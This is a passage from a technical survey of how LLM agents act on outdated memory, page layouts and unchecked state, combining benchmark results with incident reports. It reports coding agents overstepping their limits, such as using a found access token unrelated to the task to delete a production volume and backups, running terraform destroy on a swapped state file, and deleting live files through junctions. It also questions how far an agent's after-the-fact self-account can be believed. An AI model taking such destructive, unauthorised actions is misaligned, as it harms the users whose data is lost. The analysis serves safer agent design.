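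This raised GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%, but most of the gain came from the direct and false-premise queries. On ordinary requests it reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) attributes these remaining failures to how the reply is written and proposes auditing the draft. A draft depends on a fact about the user if changing that fact would change the draft's substance, even if the draft never mentions the fact. For example, a route along cycle paths depends on the condition of the user's leg.

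### From an outdated belief to an outdated action

STALE grades written replies. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, that STALE measures whether an agent knows a value is stale, not whether it avoids tool calls that rely on that value. The commute plan comes close to testing behaviour, but nobody carries it out.

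Agents can also fail to act on the current value even when they have it. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memories given to the agent included the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them.

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) links outdated memories to actions with consequences, though only in a simple game. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of ice and holes. Stepping into a hole ends the episode, which the researchers count as a death. The agent's memory has one entry per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The researchers then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal.

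The agent played under four conditions: with no memory, with the whole outdated memory, with a memory that the model had checked once against the current grid, and with one that the model had checked in batches of ten entries. The batch method, called OMCD, removes every entry the model judges stale and repeats the check if the grid changes during play. For each condition, the table gives the percentage of 250 episodes that ended in death. In these episodes, clustered changes to the grid before play began had made about 14% of entries stale.

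| Memory | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Outdated, unchecked | 74.4 | 49.6 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Checked once | 66.0 | 34.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Checked in batches | 31.6 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In all four conditions, the agents could see the entire current grid at every step, including any cell that had become a hole. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the outdated memory still made death more than twice as likely as no memory and cut the success rate from 28.8% to 14.4%. Fatal episodes lasted about 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for successful ones, which suggests that the agent walked straight into cells its memory listed as safe.

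Checking the memory removed most of this harm, but not in every setting. When the grid changed during play, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with the unchecked memory than with the batch check. In the clustered condition, no model died less often with a checked memory than with none, which is unsurprising because a map adds nothing when the whole grid is visible. An agent on a real website sees one page at a time and may need its memory of the others, so the experiment is better evidence that stale memory does harm than that discarding memory helps.

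Sun and Zhang also replaced GPT-4o's judgments of which entries were stale with perfect labels. This did not detectably improve on the batch check. In some fatal episodes, the check had already removed the false entry, but the agent still stepped into a plainly visible hole.

Some models were much less reliable when checking against an image. The F1 score combines missed stale entries and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect detection. With an image, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 and GLM-5.1 only 0.067, although GLM-5.1 had averaged above 0.88 with the grid as text. GLM-5.1 flagged as stale 4.5% of the "safe" entries for cells that had become holes and 5.0% of those for cells that were still safe, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to the image. An agent that checks its memory against screenshots could fail in the same way while giving fluent reasons.

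### Time stamps and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to store each fact with its date and prefer the latest version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team. Similarity search ranked an outdated value first for 53% of the 468 test questions. Entries for the old and new teams both name the athlete, so they match a question about the current team roughly equally well.

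Putting the newer of the two closest matches first brought the current value to the top for 92.5% of questions. But the old value usually remained just below it, and for 97.4% of questions the first five results contained both a current and an outdated version. When Murshed had two language models answer from such results, one did worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. In a separate comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the other results. Without visible dates, one model's accuracy differed by 29.5 percentage points between the two methods, and the other's by 65.6.

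Overwriting the old version of a fact avoids mixing it with the new one, but the software must detect when two sentences concern the same fact. When entries used full names throughout, matching them against a list of names put the current value first for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Matching short forms by their spelling reached 71.4%. Overwriting after a false match is also worse than a poor ranking, because it deletes a fact that may still be true.

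A time stamp can only rank versions that the agent has recorded. If a shop raised its price yesterday and the agent last looked on Monday, Monday's price is the newest in the store. An expiry date covers this case by making a fact unusable after a set time, whether or not anything has changed. The difficulty is choosing the time. Rearranging the earlier formula for random changes at an average rate of λ gives the longest time for which the chance of a change stays within a tolerated risk p:

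T = −ln(1 − p) / λ.

With a tolerated risk of 5%, T is about 74 minutes for a price that changes once a day on average and about six months for a postal address that changes every ten years. A single expiry period for the whole memory would therefore be far too long for prices or needlessly short for addresses. Some facts have a stated expiry time, such as an offer that runs until midnight, and need no estimate.

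### Links from a fact to its source

Invalidation, as in Concord, replaces the estimate with notice of an actual change. The software has to know where each fact came from and learn when that source changes. The connection between a fact and its source is easily lost. Ding and colleagues point out that a memory system that condenses many records into a summary may not preserve where each statement came from, so a later correction to a record can't be applied to the statements based on it.

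*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) argues that a stored fact isn't enough on its own. In its example, an agent has to publish items that pass a check and hold back those that fail, and it stores the verdict "passes" for an item to save effort. Later, the reason for that verdict may still hold or may have gone. If the harness supplies the stored records exactly as written, and they are the same in both cases, the model receives identical text and makes the same decision (or decides with the same probabilities, if its output is random). Publishing is wrong if the reason has gone, and holding back is wrong if it still holds.

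The agent can avoid both errors by running the check again, but the result was stored so that it wouldn't have to. Otherwise, something outside the stored text has to change what the model receives. The software can update the verdict when its basis changes, or supply the records the verdict depends on alongside it. Reasoning more carefully about the old verdict can't replace this, because the stored text is the same whether or not the verdict still holds.

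### Reading again before a commit

If a source doesn't announce changes, and most shops don't, the agent has to recheck the facts itself. To do this, it needs to know which facts its decision depends on, but it doesn't need to estimate how fast they change. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how well models choose which facts to recheck.

In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a business, each with a link to its source record, and may inspect two of the sources. According to one memory, a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. In the test condition, a later record has withdrawn that restriction. If the agent followed the memory's link, it would see both records.

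The models rarely inspected the source with the current record, but almost always followed that record when they saw it. They chose to inspect the source in about one episode in five, and followed the current record in all 32 of those cases. Overall, they followed the outdated restriction in 116 of 150 episodes. When the experimenter redirected one of the two inspections to the source with the current record, the number of decisions that matched that record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

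Adding the date of the latest source record to every memory didn't materially change what the models inspected. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on an option under consideration did change it, and raised correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points. The outdated memory was of exactly that kind, so the same instruction might do little for an outdated price or address. When the models were allowed four inspections instead of two, they chose the critical source in 88.7% of episodes, up from 17.0%.

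For routine commits, a developer can decide in advance when a fact must be rechecked. The harness could always reread the calendar before a booking and the price before a purchase. Ding and colleagues describe a stricter version in which code rechecks an action's preconditions at execution and refuses the action if the world has changed since it was approved. This requires someone to have written down the preconditions first.

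### Blocking calls that contradict recorded task state

An agent can be given an accurate record and still act against it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures how often this happens and how code can help prevent it. The agent receives a project plan, such as selecting a vendor and placing an order. Over 44 turns, a user asks for steps out of sequence, cancels a step, and sometimes mentions finished work without wanting it repeated. The task state records whether each step is open, blocked by an earlier step, done or cancelled.

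The researchers varied how the agent received this state. It got only the conversation, an accurate checklist at every turn, or a direct instruction such as "already done". In the strongest version, a gate in the code between the agent and its tools also refused any action that contradicted the state. With Qwen3-235B and ten-step plans, the agent completed 38% of episodes without error from the conversation alone, 55% with the checklist, 84% with instructions and 98% with the gate. In one episode, the agent wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, then repeated it. When the model reasoned at length before each reply, the differences shrank, with rates of 80%, 80%, 88% and 95% in the same order.

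The gate also helped on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Zhang and colleagues built the gate's rules from the airline's policy, and Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, did not improve because it rarely attempted a forbidden change.

Such a gate needs a correct record, though it doesn't rely on the model's obedience. When the researchers added an average of about 0.8 errors per episode to the record, success fell from 98% to 72%, and at 6.5 errors it fell to 6%. The gate also has to identify which step a request refers to. After another model reworded the requests, the software still identified the step in nearly 98% of turns, but success with the gate dropped from 100% to 78% because one misread request could make a whole episode fail. On PM-Bench, the agent must recognise from free text when a planned action is due. The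 smaller model scored 63% there with the plain conversation and 55% when the software's judgment was enforced.

The gate's record changes when the user revises the plan or a tool returns a receipt for a completed step. This works for facts about the agent's own work, such as whether it has already placed an order, but it doesn't cover changes other people make. Zhang and colleagues exclude expiring facts and state shared between sessions or agents from their study. To block a booking for a slot someone else has just taken, the gate would have to reread the calendar before allowing the call.

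## Saved page layouts, recorded steps and remembered interfaces

An agent that reorders the same office supplies every month goes through the same checkout each time. Unless its harness has saved the page layout or the steps from an earlier run, the model has to work out again which button does what. With that information saved, later runs need fewer model calls, cost less and follow the same steps every time, which makes them easier to test.

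*Agentic Compilation* (2026) uses a model once to turn a task into a plan, which ordinary code then runs without calling the model at each step. A more limited approach is to give the agent fixed routines for common operations such as searching, choosing from a menu and filling in a form. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) tested such routines on 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with self-hosted copies of common kinds of websites. Removing the routines raised the agent's token use from 47.0 million to 64.9 million and lowered its success rate from 58.8% to 49.1%. Saved steps can therefore reduce token use and also improve accuracy, probably because each additional model call is another chance to make a mistake.

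### What agents save and how it breaks

Saved structure takes several forms, and some of them go wrong without any error message.

| What the agent relies on | How it goes out of date | What the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a page element | A script replaces the element | Usually an error at the next use |
| Selector | The site changes identifiers or the order of elements | An error if nothing matches, nothing if another element does |
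| Recorded sequence of actions | The site adds, removes or reorders steps | Often an error, sometimes several steps later |
| Learned workflow or skill | Its instructions describe old pages and buttons | Depends on whether anything compares it with the page |
| Map of a site | Pages move and menus change | Dead links, but not pages missing from the map |
| Knowledge from training | A site or programming interface changes after the training data ends | An error if the old method no longer works at all |

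The standard example of a visible failure is the StaleElementReferenceException in Selenium, a widely used tool for controlling browsers from code. Selenium raises it when a program uses a reference to an element that is no longer on the page. The error is inconvenient but mostly harmless, because no click has happened and the program can search for the element again.

An agent gets no error when its saved map of a site is incomplete. If a shop has added a returns page since the agent mapped its site, the agent may conclude that the shop doesn't accept returns.

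Knowledge from training is the hardest to manage, because it has no entry that a harness could date, correct or delete. Suppose a model has learned that a booking service expects dates with the day first, and the service has since switched to month first. A request for 25/04 fails because there is no month 25, but a request for 03/04, meant as 3 April, books 4 March. The harness can supply the service's current documentation, but the model has to follow it instead of what it learned.

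### The third button in the row

In the earlier example of a checkout routine that adds insurance by mistake, suppose the buttons were "Back", "Apply coupon" and "Place order", and the shop has inserted "Add insurance" before the last one. If a is the action "click the third button in the row", then

Bind(a, s_old) = "Place order" and Bind(a, s_new) = "Add insurance".

The automation software raises no error, because the page has a third button, the button is enabled, and the click works. But the click adds insurance to the basket instead of placing the order. If the routine ends there, it reports an order that doesn't exist. If it waits for a confirmation page, it eventually fails, but the insurance is already in the basket and the error message points to the wrong step.

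The result depends on how the routine identifies the button.

| Button saved as | After the insertion | If the shop instead renames the button "Buy now" |
|---|---|---|
| Third in the row | Clicks "Add insurance" | Clicks the right button |
| Label "Place order" | Clicks the right button | Finds no match and reports an error |
| Identifier in the page's code | Clicks the right button if the identifier is unchanged | Clicks the right button if the identifier is unchanged |

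For a step that commits to something, such as a purchase, finding the button by its label is better than relying on its saved position, even if shops rename buttons more often than they move them. This is because the routine stops when it can't find the label, whereas it may press a different button if the layout has changed.

Whether a reference still leads to the right button after an update depends on how the page makes the change. If a script inserts the new button and leaves the others alone, the reference still leads to "Place order". If the script rebuilds the row, the program gets an error when it uses the reference. But some web frameworks update a row by reusing its existing elements in order. They change the third element's text to "Add insurance" and add a fourth element for "Place order". The old reference then leads to "Add insurance", and the program gets no error.

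### Repairs that wait for an error

Software testers have long dealt with this problem, because they record click sequences to test websites that their colleagues keep changing. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents' learned skills on changed websites, summarises research showing that these recorded scripts break mostly because selectors and page structure change, and less often because the site has dropped a function. The original goal is therefore usually still achievable, so a repair is worth attempting.

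*Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a repair that needs no language model. The software keeps a file of selectors that have worked before. If one of them finds nothing within a time limit, the software deletes that entry and searches the page for the missing element alone, so when a site changes one button, only one entry needs replacing. The software tries test identifiers, accessibility labels, style names and visible text in a set order. If it finds a match, it saves the new selector and tries the action again. Otherwise, it marks the step as failed and takes a screenshot for whoever investigates.

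*Agentic Compilation* describes a design that calls the model when a selector finds nothing, or when a run finishes but the extracted data doesn't have the expected form. The model may replace a failed selector but not change the order of the steps, so a repair can't turn into a new plan.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses stored Python programs to fetch current answers to 320 questions from live websites. During the evaluation period, about 5% of the programs needed repair because a site had changed, and an agent that examined the live page got all of them running again. However, the repair starts only after an exception, an empty result or an obviously invalid answer. If a shop inserts a column of list prices before the column of sale prices, a program that reads the second column may return a plausible but wrong price. Such an error would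 not trigger a repair, so more than 5% of the programs may have broken.

None of the checks for a missing element would catch the insurance button, because the selector does find a button. If the routine expects an order number, a check on the final data could catch the error, but only after the click.

A repair can also choose the wrong replacement. On a page with twelve products, a search for the text "Add to bag" finds twelve buttons, and software that takes the first one may buy the wrong product. The search needs context, such as the product name next to the button.

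An agent can fail even when its stored steps are correct. *SkillShift-Bench* points out that an agent chooses its skills during a task, so it may use one where it doesn't apply. A checkout routine can match every button on the page and still be wrong because the basket is empty. Repairing the stored script can't prevent this, so the researchers adapt the component that runs the skills instead of the skills themselves.

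### Old workflows on a redesigned site

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested saved workflows on a real redesign. It ran 180 tasks on versions 15, 16 and 18.9 of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The users' goals stayed the same, but the DOM, the selectors and the order of some pages changed.

The SKILL.nb paper compares its own method with two others. Agent Workflow Memory turns past runs into workflows and gives them to the model as text. ReasoningBank does the same with more general strategies. SKILL.nb stores workflows as notebooks that mix written instructions with code. Each method ran on version 18.9 twice, once starting with no memory and once starting with the memory it had built on version 15.

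| Method | Starting fresh on 18.9 | With memory from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The new version wasn't harder in itself, since all three methods did better on it than on version 15 when they started fresh. El Hattami and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that newer GitLab versions may be closer to what recent models learned in training. If so, what a model learned about a site may also fail to match an older installation. In the logs of the two text-based methods, they found that the old memories often contained click identifiers that no longer existed and procedures that depended on the old page layout.

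SKILL.nb avoids this by putting a check, called a gate, before and after each step. Each step also contains its purpose, written instructions and sometimes code. If the gates pass, the code runs. If they fail, the agent follows the written instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the purpose alone. In the checkout example, the gate before the click could check that the button is labelled "Place order", and the gate after it could check for an order number.

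The drop of 11 to 14 percentage points for the other methods may overstate the harm from old memory. In the study's main benchmark, runs that start fresh build up memory from task to task. If the fresh GitLab runs did too, they could learn about the new version as they went, while the runs with old memory had to discard anything new after each task. A run with no memory at all would show how much of the drop came from misleading memories. The old workflows did little for SKILL.nb's success rate. Although it had already attempted the same tasks on version 15, its old memory raised its number of successes only from 110 to 111.

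Another experiment gives more direct evidence for combining code, words and gates. The complete system succeeded on 38.4% of 258 hard tasks from WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena. The success rate was 33.3% with instructions in words only, 31.0% with code only and 32.6% without gates. Without gates, the rate at which updates broke something that had worked before also rose, from 3.3% to 18.6%.

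Gates have to test the right conditions. *ReUseIt* (2025) builds workflows from an agent's successes and failures, and has the agent analyse the page's state as it works. According to El Hattami and colleagues, its checks rely on a language model's reading of screenshots, which can vary from run to run. Gates written in code give the same answer every time but cover only the conditions that a person or model specified.

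### Refreshing a stored map

WebChallenger saves a map of each site and updates it from the live page. Before the first task, a program clicks through the site and records where each element leads. It skips buttons with labels such as "delete" or "submit" so that mapping doesn't change the site. For each page, the map includes a structure called PageMem, which divides the page into sections, each with a one-sentence summary and a list of the elements a user can operate.

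When the agent returns to a page, PageMem checks each stored section. For an ordinary section, it gets the current elements from the browser and compares them with the stored list to find added or removed elements and input fields whose values have changed. It then replaces the stored list with the current one. If at least three elements have appeared or disappeared, a model also rewrites the summary. For long lists and tables, a model writes a new summary from a screenshot every time.

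If the shop has added an insurance button, the comparison shows one new element. The agent then chooses from a list of four buttons with their current labels, so it has no reason to click the third one without checking its label.

The summary stays the same, however, because one new button is below the threshold of three. A new ticket price wouldn't change it either, since a price is usually plain text and the comparison covers only elements a user can operate. The agent uses the summaries to decide which sections to read in full. When it opens a section, it gets the current text and reuses an earlier extract only if the content is identical. But an old summary can make the agent skip the section and miss the new price.

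The published procedure also refreshes the stored sections without dividing the page into sections again, so it could miss a section the site has added since the first visit. The agent does check separately for pop-up dialogs.

Removing the memory lowered the success rate on the 165 WebArena tasks from 58.8% to 51.2%, a difference of about a dozen tasks. Success fell from 56.5% to 43.4% on the shopping site, but stayed the same on the forum and rose slightly on the map site. The memory reduced token use by only about 2%, far less than the fixed routines did.

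Hwang and colleagues mapped the sites before the test, and the layouts stayed the same throughout. Their figures therefore measure how much a map helps, but not how well the refresh copes with a redesign.

### Old pages for reading, current pages for acting

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Web$hell, a system for agents that both search the web and operate sites. The system applies different rules to reading and acting. It converts each page into pieces of information and actions, each with its own address. For example, a size in a clothing shop's table has one address as text and a linked address for the action that selects it.

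The agent can search and reread stored pages without loading them again. If an action changes a page, Web$hell stores the new state under a new address and keeps the old state as read-only. An agent comparing products can therefore look back at earlier versions of a page. A list of stored pages shows which ones are still open in the browser.

Web$hell performs actions on the live page. If the page is still open, Web$hell clicks the corresponding control there. If it has to reopen the page, it first checks the current content. If it can't confirm that the requested control is there, it returns the current page to the agent without clicking. Some stored states can't be reopened, such as a form that was half filled in when its tab closed. For these, Web$hell returns a message explaining that the agent can't act directly from that state.

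How well this protects the checkout depends on which details must match. An agent that compares only the button's position would not distinguish "Place order" from "Add insurance", as it would by comparing the label. Confirming the button also does not verify that the price is still acceptable. An open page can change while the model is working, a problem that pre-action validation addresses.

On 789 tasks from WebArena-Verified, an agent using Web$hell succeeded in 67.9%, compared with 57.8% for an agent with separate tools for searching, browsing and reading stored files. Across this and a second navigation benchmark, the Web$hell agent averaged 15.0 turns and cost $0.022 per task, while the other agent averaged 24.1 turns and cost $0.024. The comparison covers the whole interface, so it does not measure how often the confirmation step prevented a wrong click.

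### When the page structure is older than the screenshot

A saved copy of a page can mislead an agent even if it is only seconds old. Many harnesses give the model both a screenshot and a text version of the page, captured at slightly different moments. If the harness captures the text first and a share price changes before it takes the screenshot, the text contains the old price and the screenshot shows the new one.

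In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a model follows. They collected 225 discrepancies from 38 live websites without editing the pages. Two annotators then carried out human-style audits of the screenshots, leaving 42 usable cases where a ticker, clock or counter had changed between the two captures.

Four open models had to state the value on the screen when the accompanying text gave an outdated one. They followed the text in 38% to 88% of cases, although they read the screenshots correctly at least 94% of the time when given nothing else. Other discrepancies, such as a hidden description that differed from a button's visible label, rarely misled them. An old value of the same field is more convincing, and a harness produces this mismatch when a page updates between captures.

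The sample is small (42 cases from 11 sites), and the open models have at most 30 billion parameters. But GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in a test with 120 screenshots and deliberately edited page text. It followed the edited text in 51% of the cases where it had read the screenshot correctly on its own. Two people who saw both versions followed the wrong text only 3% of the time.

The effect on clicks depended on how the model had to specify its target. Zhang and colleagues swapped labels in the page text, left the screenshot alone and asked one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to click a particular element. It followed the false text in 11% of cases when it gave coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's identifier, 90% when it gave a number from a list and 98% when it gave a label. In DYNWEB, by contrast, element references protected agents from layout changes that defeated coordinates, so references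 are safer when the page has moved since the screenshot. Coordinates are safer when the page text is older than the screenshot, but in Zhang and colleagues' test the model using them missed the target 43% of the time even when text and screenshot agreed.

In short browser tasks that needed at least two steps, the researchers falsified the text only at the first step. Models that followed the false text recovered in at most 3% of cases, even though their later observations were correct.

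Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative largely corrected its answers about what was on the screen. A similar instruction barely helped the open models when they had to click, and they still followed the false text in 92% to 97% of cases. The researchers then had a model examine a cropped picture of the chosen element before each click, and the software blocked the click if the picture didn't match the goal. This reduced wrong clicks to between 22% and 38%, but the agents completed hardly any more tasks. When the software instead searched the other elements for one that matched, the error rate fell from nearly 100% to between 56% and 75%, but each action required about two extra model queries.

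### What saved structure is worth

Reuse can substantially reduce token use. When El Hattami and colleagues ran the WebArena-Verified tasks five times with varied wording and starting pages, SKILL.nb's token use per successful task fell to 69.2% of its initial level. Its success rate rose from 53.7% to 55.7%, while competing methods' rates fell by 4.6 to 7.0 percentage points.

Whether the saving from replaying a recorded routine justifies the risk depends on the action. Kim and colleagues measured a cost of $0.022 per navigation task, so replay without any model could save at most about two cents a run. If a wrong click costs the user $20, one unnoticed error in about 900 runs cancels the entire saving. With a model ten times as expensive, one error in about 90 runs would cancel it. Replay is easier to justify for a routine that only reads pages, or whose steps are easy to undo, because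 an error does much less harm. A checkout routine can still use saved steps to reach the last page, then compare the final button's label and the total with what the user asked for, which takes a few lines of code and no model call.

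## Acting on a state that was never inspected

Most of the errors described so far began with an observation that was once correct. An agent can also act on an assumption about a part of the system it has never inspected. For example, it might delete a folder that it mistakes for a spare copy. Its reason for acting, R(s), was false from the start, so a monitor would have no change to report.

Suppose the system could be in state s₁ or state s₂, and the agent's observation is the same in both:

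O(s₁) = O(s₂), but R(s₁) is true and R(s₂) is false.

The agent can't tell the two states apart by reasoning more carefully, just as reasoning alone can't show whether the basis for a stored verdict still holds. It needs a read-only query q whose answer differs between the two states (q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂)). A query with the same answer in both doesn't help distinguish them, even if running it looks diligent.

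The best-documented examples come from coding agents, probably because developers give them the power to delete things.

### PocketOS: a staging task and a production volume

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, it lost its production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

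In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's programming interface, deleting the production data and the backups that Railway kept with the volume.

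The request contained only the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The delete command applies to the volume and all its data. Neither Crane nor Railway explains whether staging and production shared this volume or whether the agent had used the identifier of a production-only volume.

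In either case, a read-only query should have shown whether the volume was in production. The same documentation describes one query that lists a project's volumes and another that looks up a volume in a given environment, and Railway's command-line tool also has a command for listing volumes. If the agent had looked up the identifier in the production environment, it would have found the volume there.

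The agent's assumptions are less certain than its actions. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the identifier. Crane treats this as a confession, but the model has no separate record of the computation that produced the command. It generated its answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a question about the reason for it. An account of a careless guess is a likely reply to that question whether or not a guess was the cause. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, also advised caution because some details came from the chatbot.

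A log of the commands the agent ran before the deletion would be better evidence. If the log contained no lookup of the volume, it would show that the agent hadn't checked. Crane quotes the deletion command and the confession, but not such a log.

Railway's statement, which Mahmoud Abdelwahab published as *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The two accounts differ on the damage, mainly because Crane wrote first. About 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*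 (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery, and calls it "apparently in full". The three-month gap in the data therefore lasted a weekend, although the claim that nothing is missing comes only from Railway.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong record of what existed

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs data courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), he describes how an agent deleted the platform that held two and a half years of homework and projects.

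The platform ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written configuration. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which links each item in the configuration, such as "course database", to the identifier of the actual resource at AWS. The command `terraform apply` creates anything the configuration requires that the state file doesn't list. The command `terraform destroy` deletes what the state file lists, so what gets deleted depends entirely on which state file is in place.

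On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was adding a new website to the existing Terraform setup. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole course platform as missing and started to build another. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

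Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the Terraform folder, which included the state file, from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It later said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The state file now described the production platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the private network and the load balancers. AWS's automated snapshots of the database disappeared too.

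The agent's argument would have been sound for the state file that Terraform had created that evening. But the agent had since replaced that file with an older one. Since it had made the change itself, it only needed to check the file before running the command. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the clean-up deleted the platform because the old state file was by then in use.

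Listing the names in the state file might not have revealed the mistake, because Terraform had built the duplicates from the same configuration as the originals, so both sets had the same names. But AWS assigns each resource a different identifier, which `terraform show` prints. The agent had already worked out which resources were duplicates, so it could have compared their identifiers with those in the state file and stopped at the first one that didn't belong to a duplicate. Terraform also normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline refers to an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation.

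AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, describes the data as lost and leaves out the recovery. Grigorev's account is more reliable because he was there and blames himself.

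### 614 links out of a test folder

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The press reports rely on that post, which is no longer online, so TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026) uses the word "allegedly". The figures come from logs the developer posted, and the reports mention no independent check of those logs.

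A second article, TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, reports that the developer had ordered eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-option data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the files, and was going to delete the old one first.

According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, the old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows file-system entry that looks like a folder but leads to a folder elsewhere, in this case back to the live files. The agent wrote a Python script to delete the mirror, and the script followed the junctions and deleted the live files too. It deleted 55,550 files in total. It also destroyed most of the local data of Git, the version-control system that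 could have restored earlier versions. Git's index still listed 7,221 files, but their contents were gone. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, a Turkish report, notes that the number of files the developer recovered is unconfirmed.

The script evidently treated everything inside the mirror folder as part of the mirror. Centrum.cz reports that the agent had written the script not to follow symbolic links, which are pointers similar to junctions. If that is right, the agent had thought of the danger but used a test that couldn't detect it. Python's usual test for symbolic links returns "false" for a junction, as it does for an ordinary folder.

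Tests that distinguish the two were available. *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction* records the addition of one to Python, and Eryk Sun (2021) explains in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows* that Python's function for deleting a folder tree already treats junctions as symbolic links. The agent could also have resolved every path to its real location and refused to delete anything outside the mirror. It would also have helped to count the files first. The same walk through the folders, without the deletions, would have shown 55,550 files in a mirror that had only 7,332 of its own.

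All this makes the story technically credible but doesn't confirm it. A list of incidents by yurukusa, who develops a safety add-on for Claude Code, includes an earlier report of an agent that followed a junction and deleted a user's entire directory, but the list also promotes the add-on. Developers also sometimes blame the wrong program. One reported that Claude Code kept wiping uncommitted work, then later traced the fault to their own tool.

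### Whether the last action worked

An agent can make the same kind of assumption about its own work, treating an action as done because it issued the command. The best-known case dates from July 2025, when a product manager was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer and wanted to move some files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and tried to move the files there. If the destination of a Windows move command isn't an existing folder, Windows can treat it as a new name for the file. In the user's reconstruction, each file was therefore given the same name and overwrote the one before.

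Listing the directory after the first command would have revealed the missing folder while all the files were still in place. Checking the result of one step also checks the precondition of the next, so it is useful even when the step itself is harmless.

A success message can't replace a listing of what exists. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, a user describes trying to delete a volume that was no longer attached to any service. The command-line tool reported the volume as deleted, and the API returned "true", but fresh listings still showed it with the same identifier. The user tried five approaches and checked each with two separate queries. The error left the data in place, but an agent that trusted the message would have told its user that the data no longer existed.

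To check a result properly, the agent or its harness has to write down the expected outcome before acting, then read the live state again with a query that doesn't depend on the action's own reply. The expected outcome should cover what must stay the same as well as what must change. In the mirror case, a check that the old mirror was gone would have passed despite the problem, which a count of the live files would have revealed.

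How much a failed check helps depends on what the agent can still do about it.

| Action | What a fresh look reveals | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Create a folder | The folder is missing | Create it before moving any files |
| Open an article | It is the wrong article | Go back |
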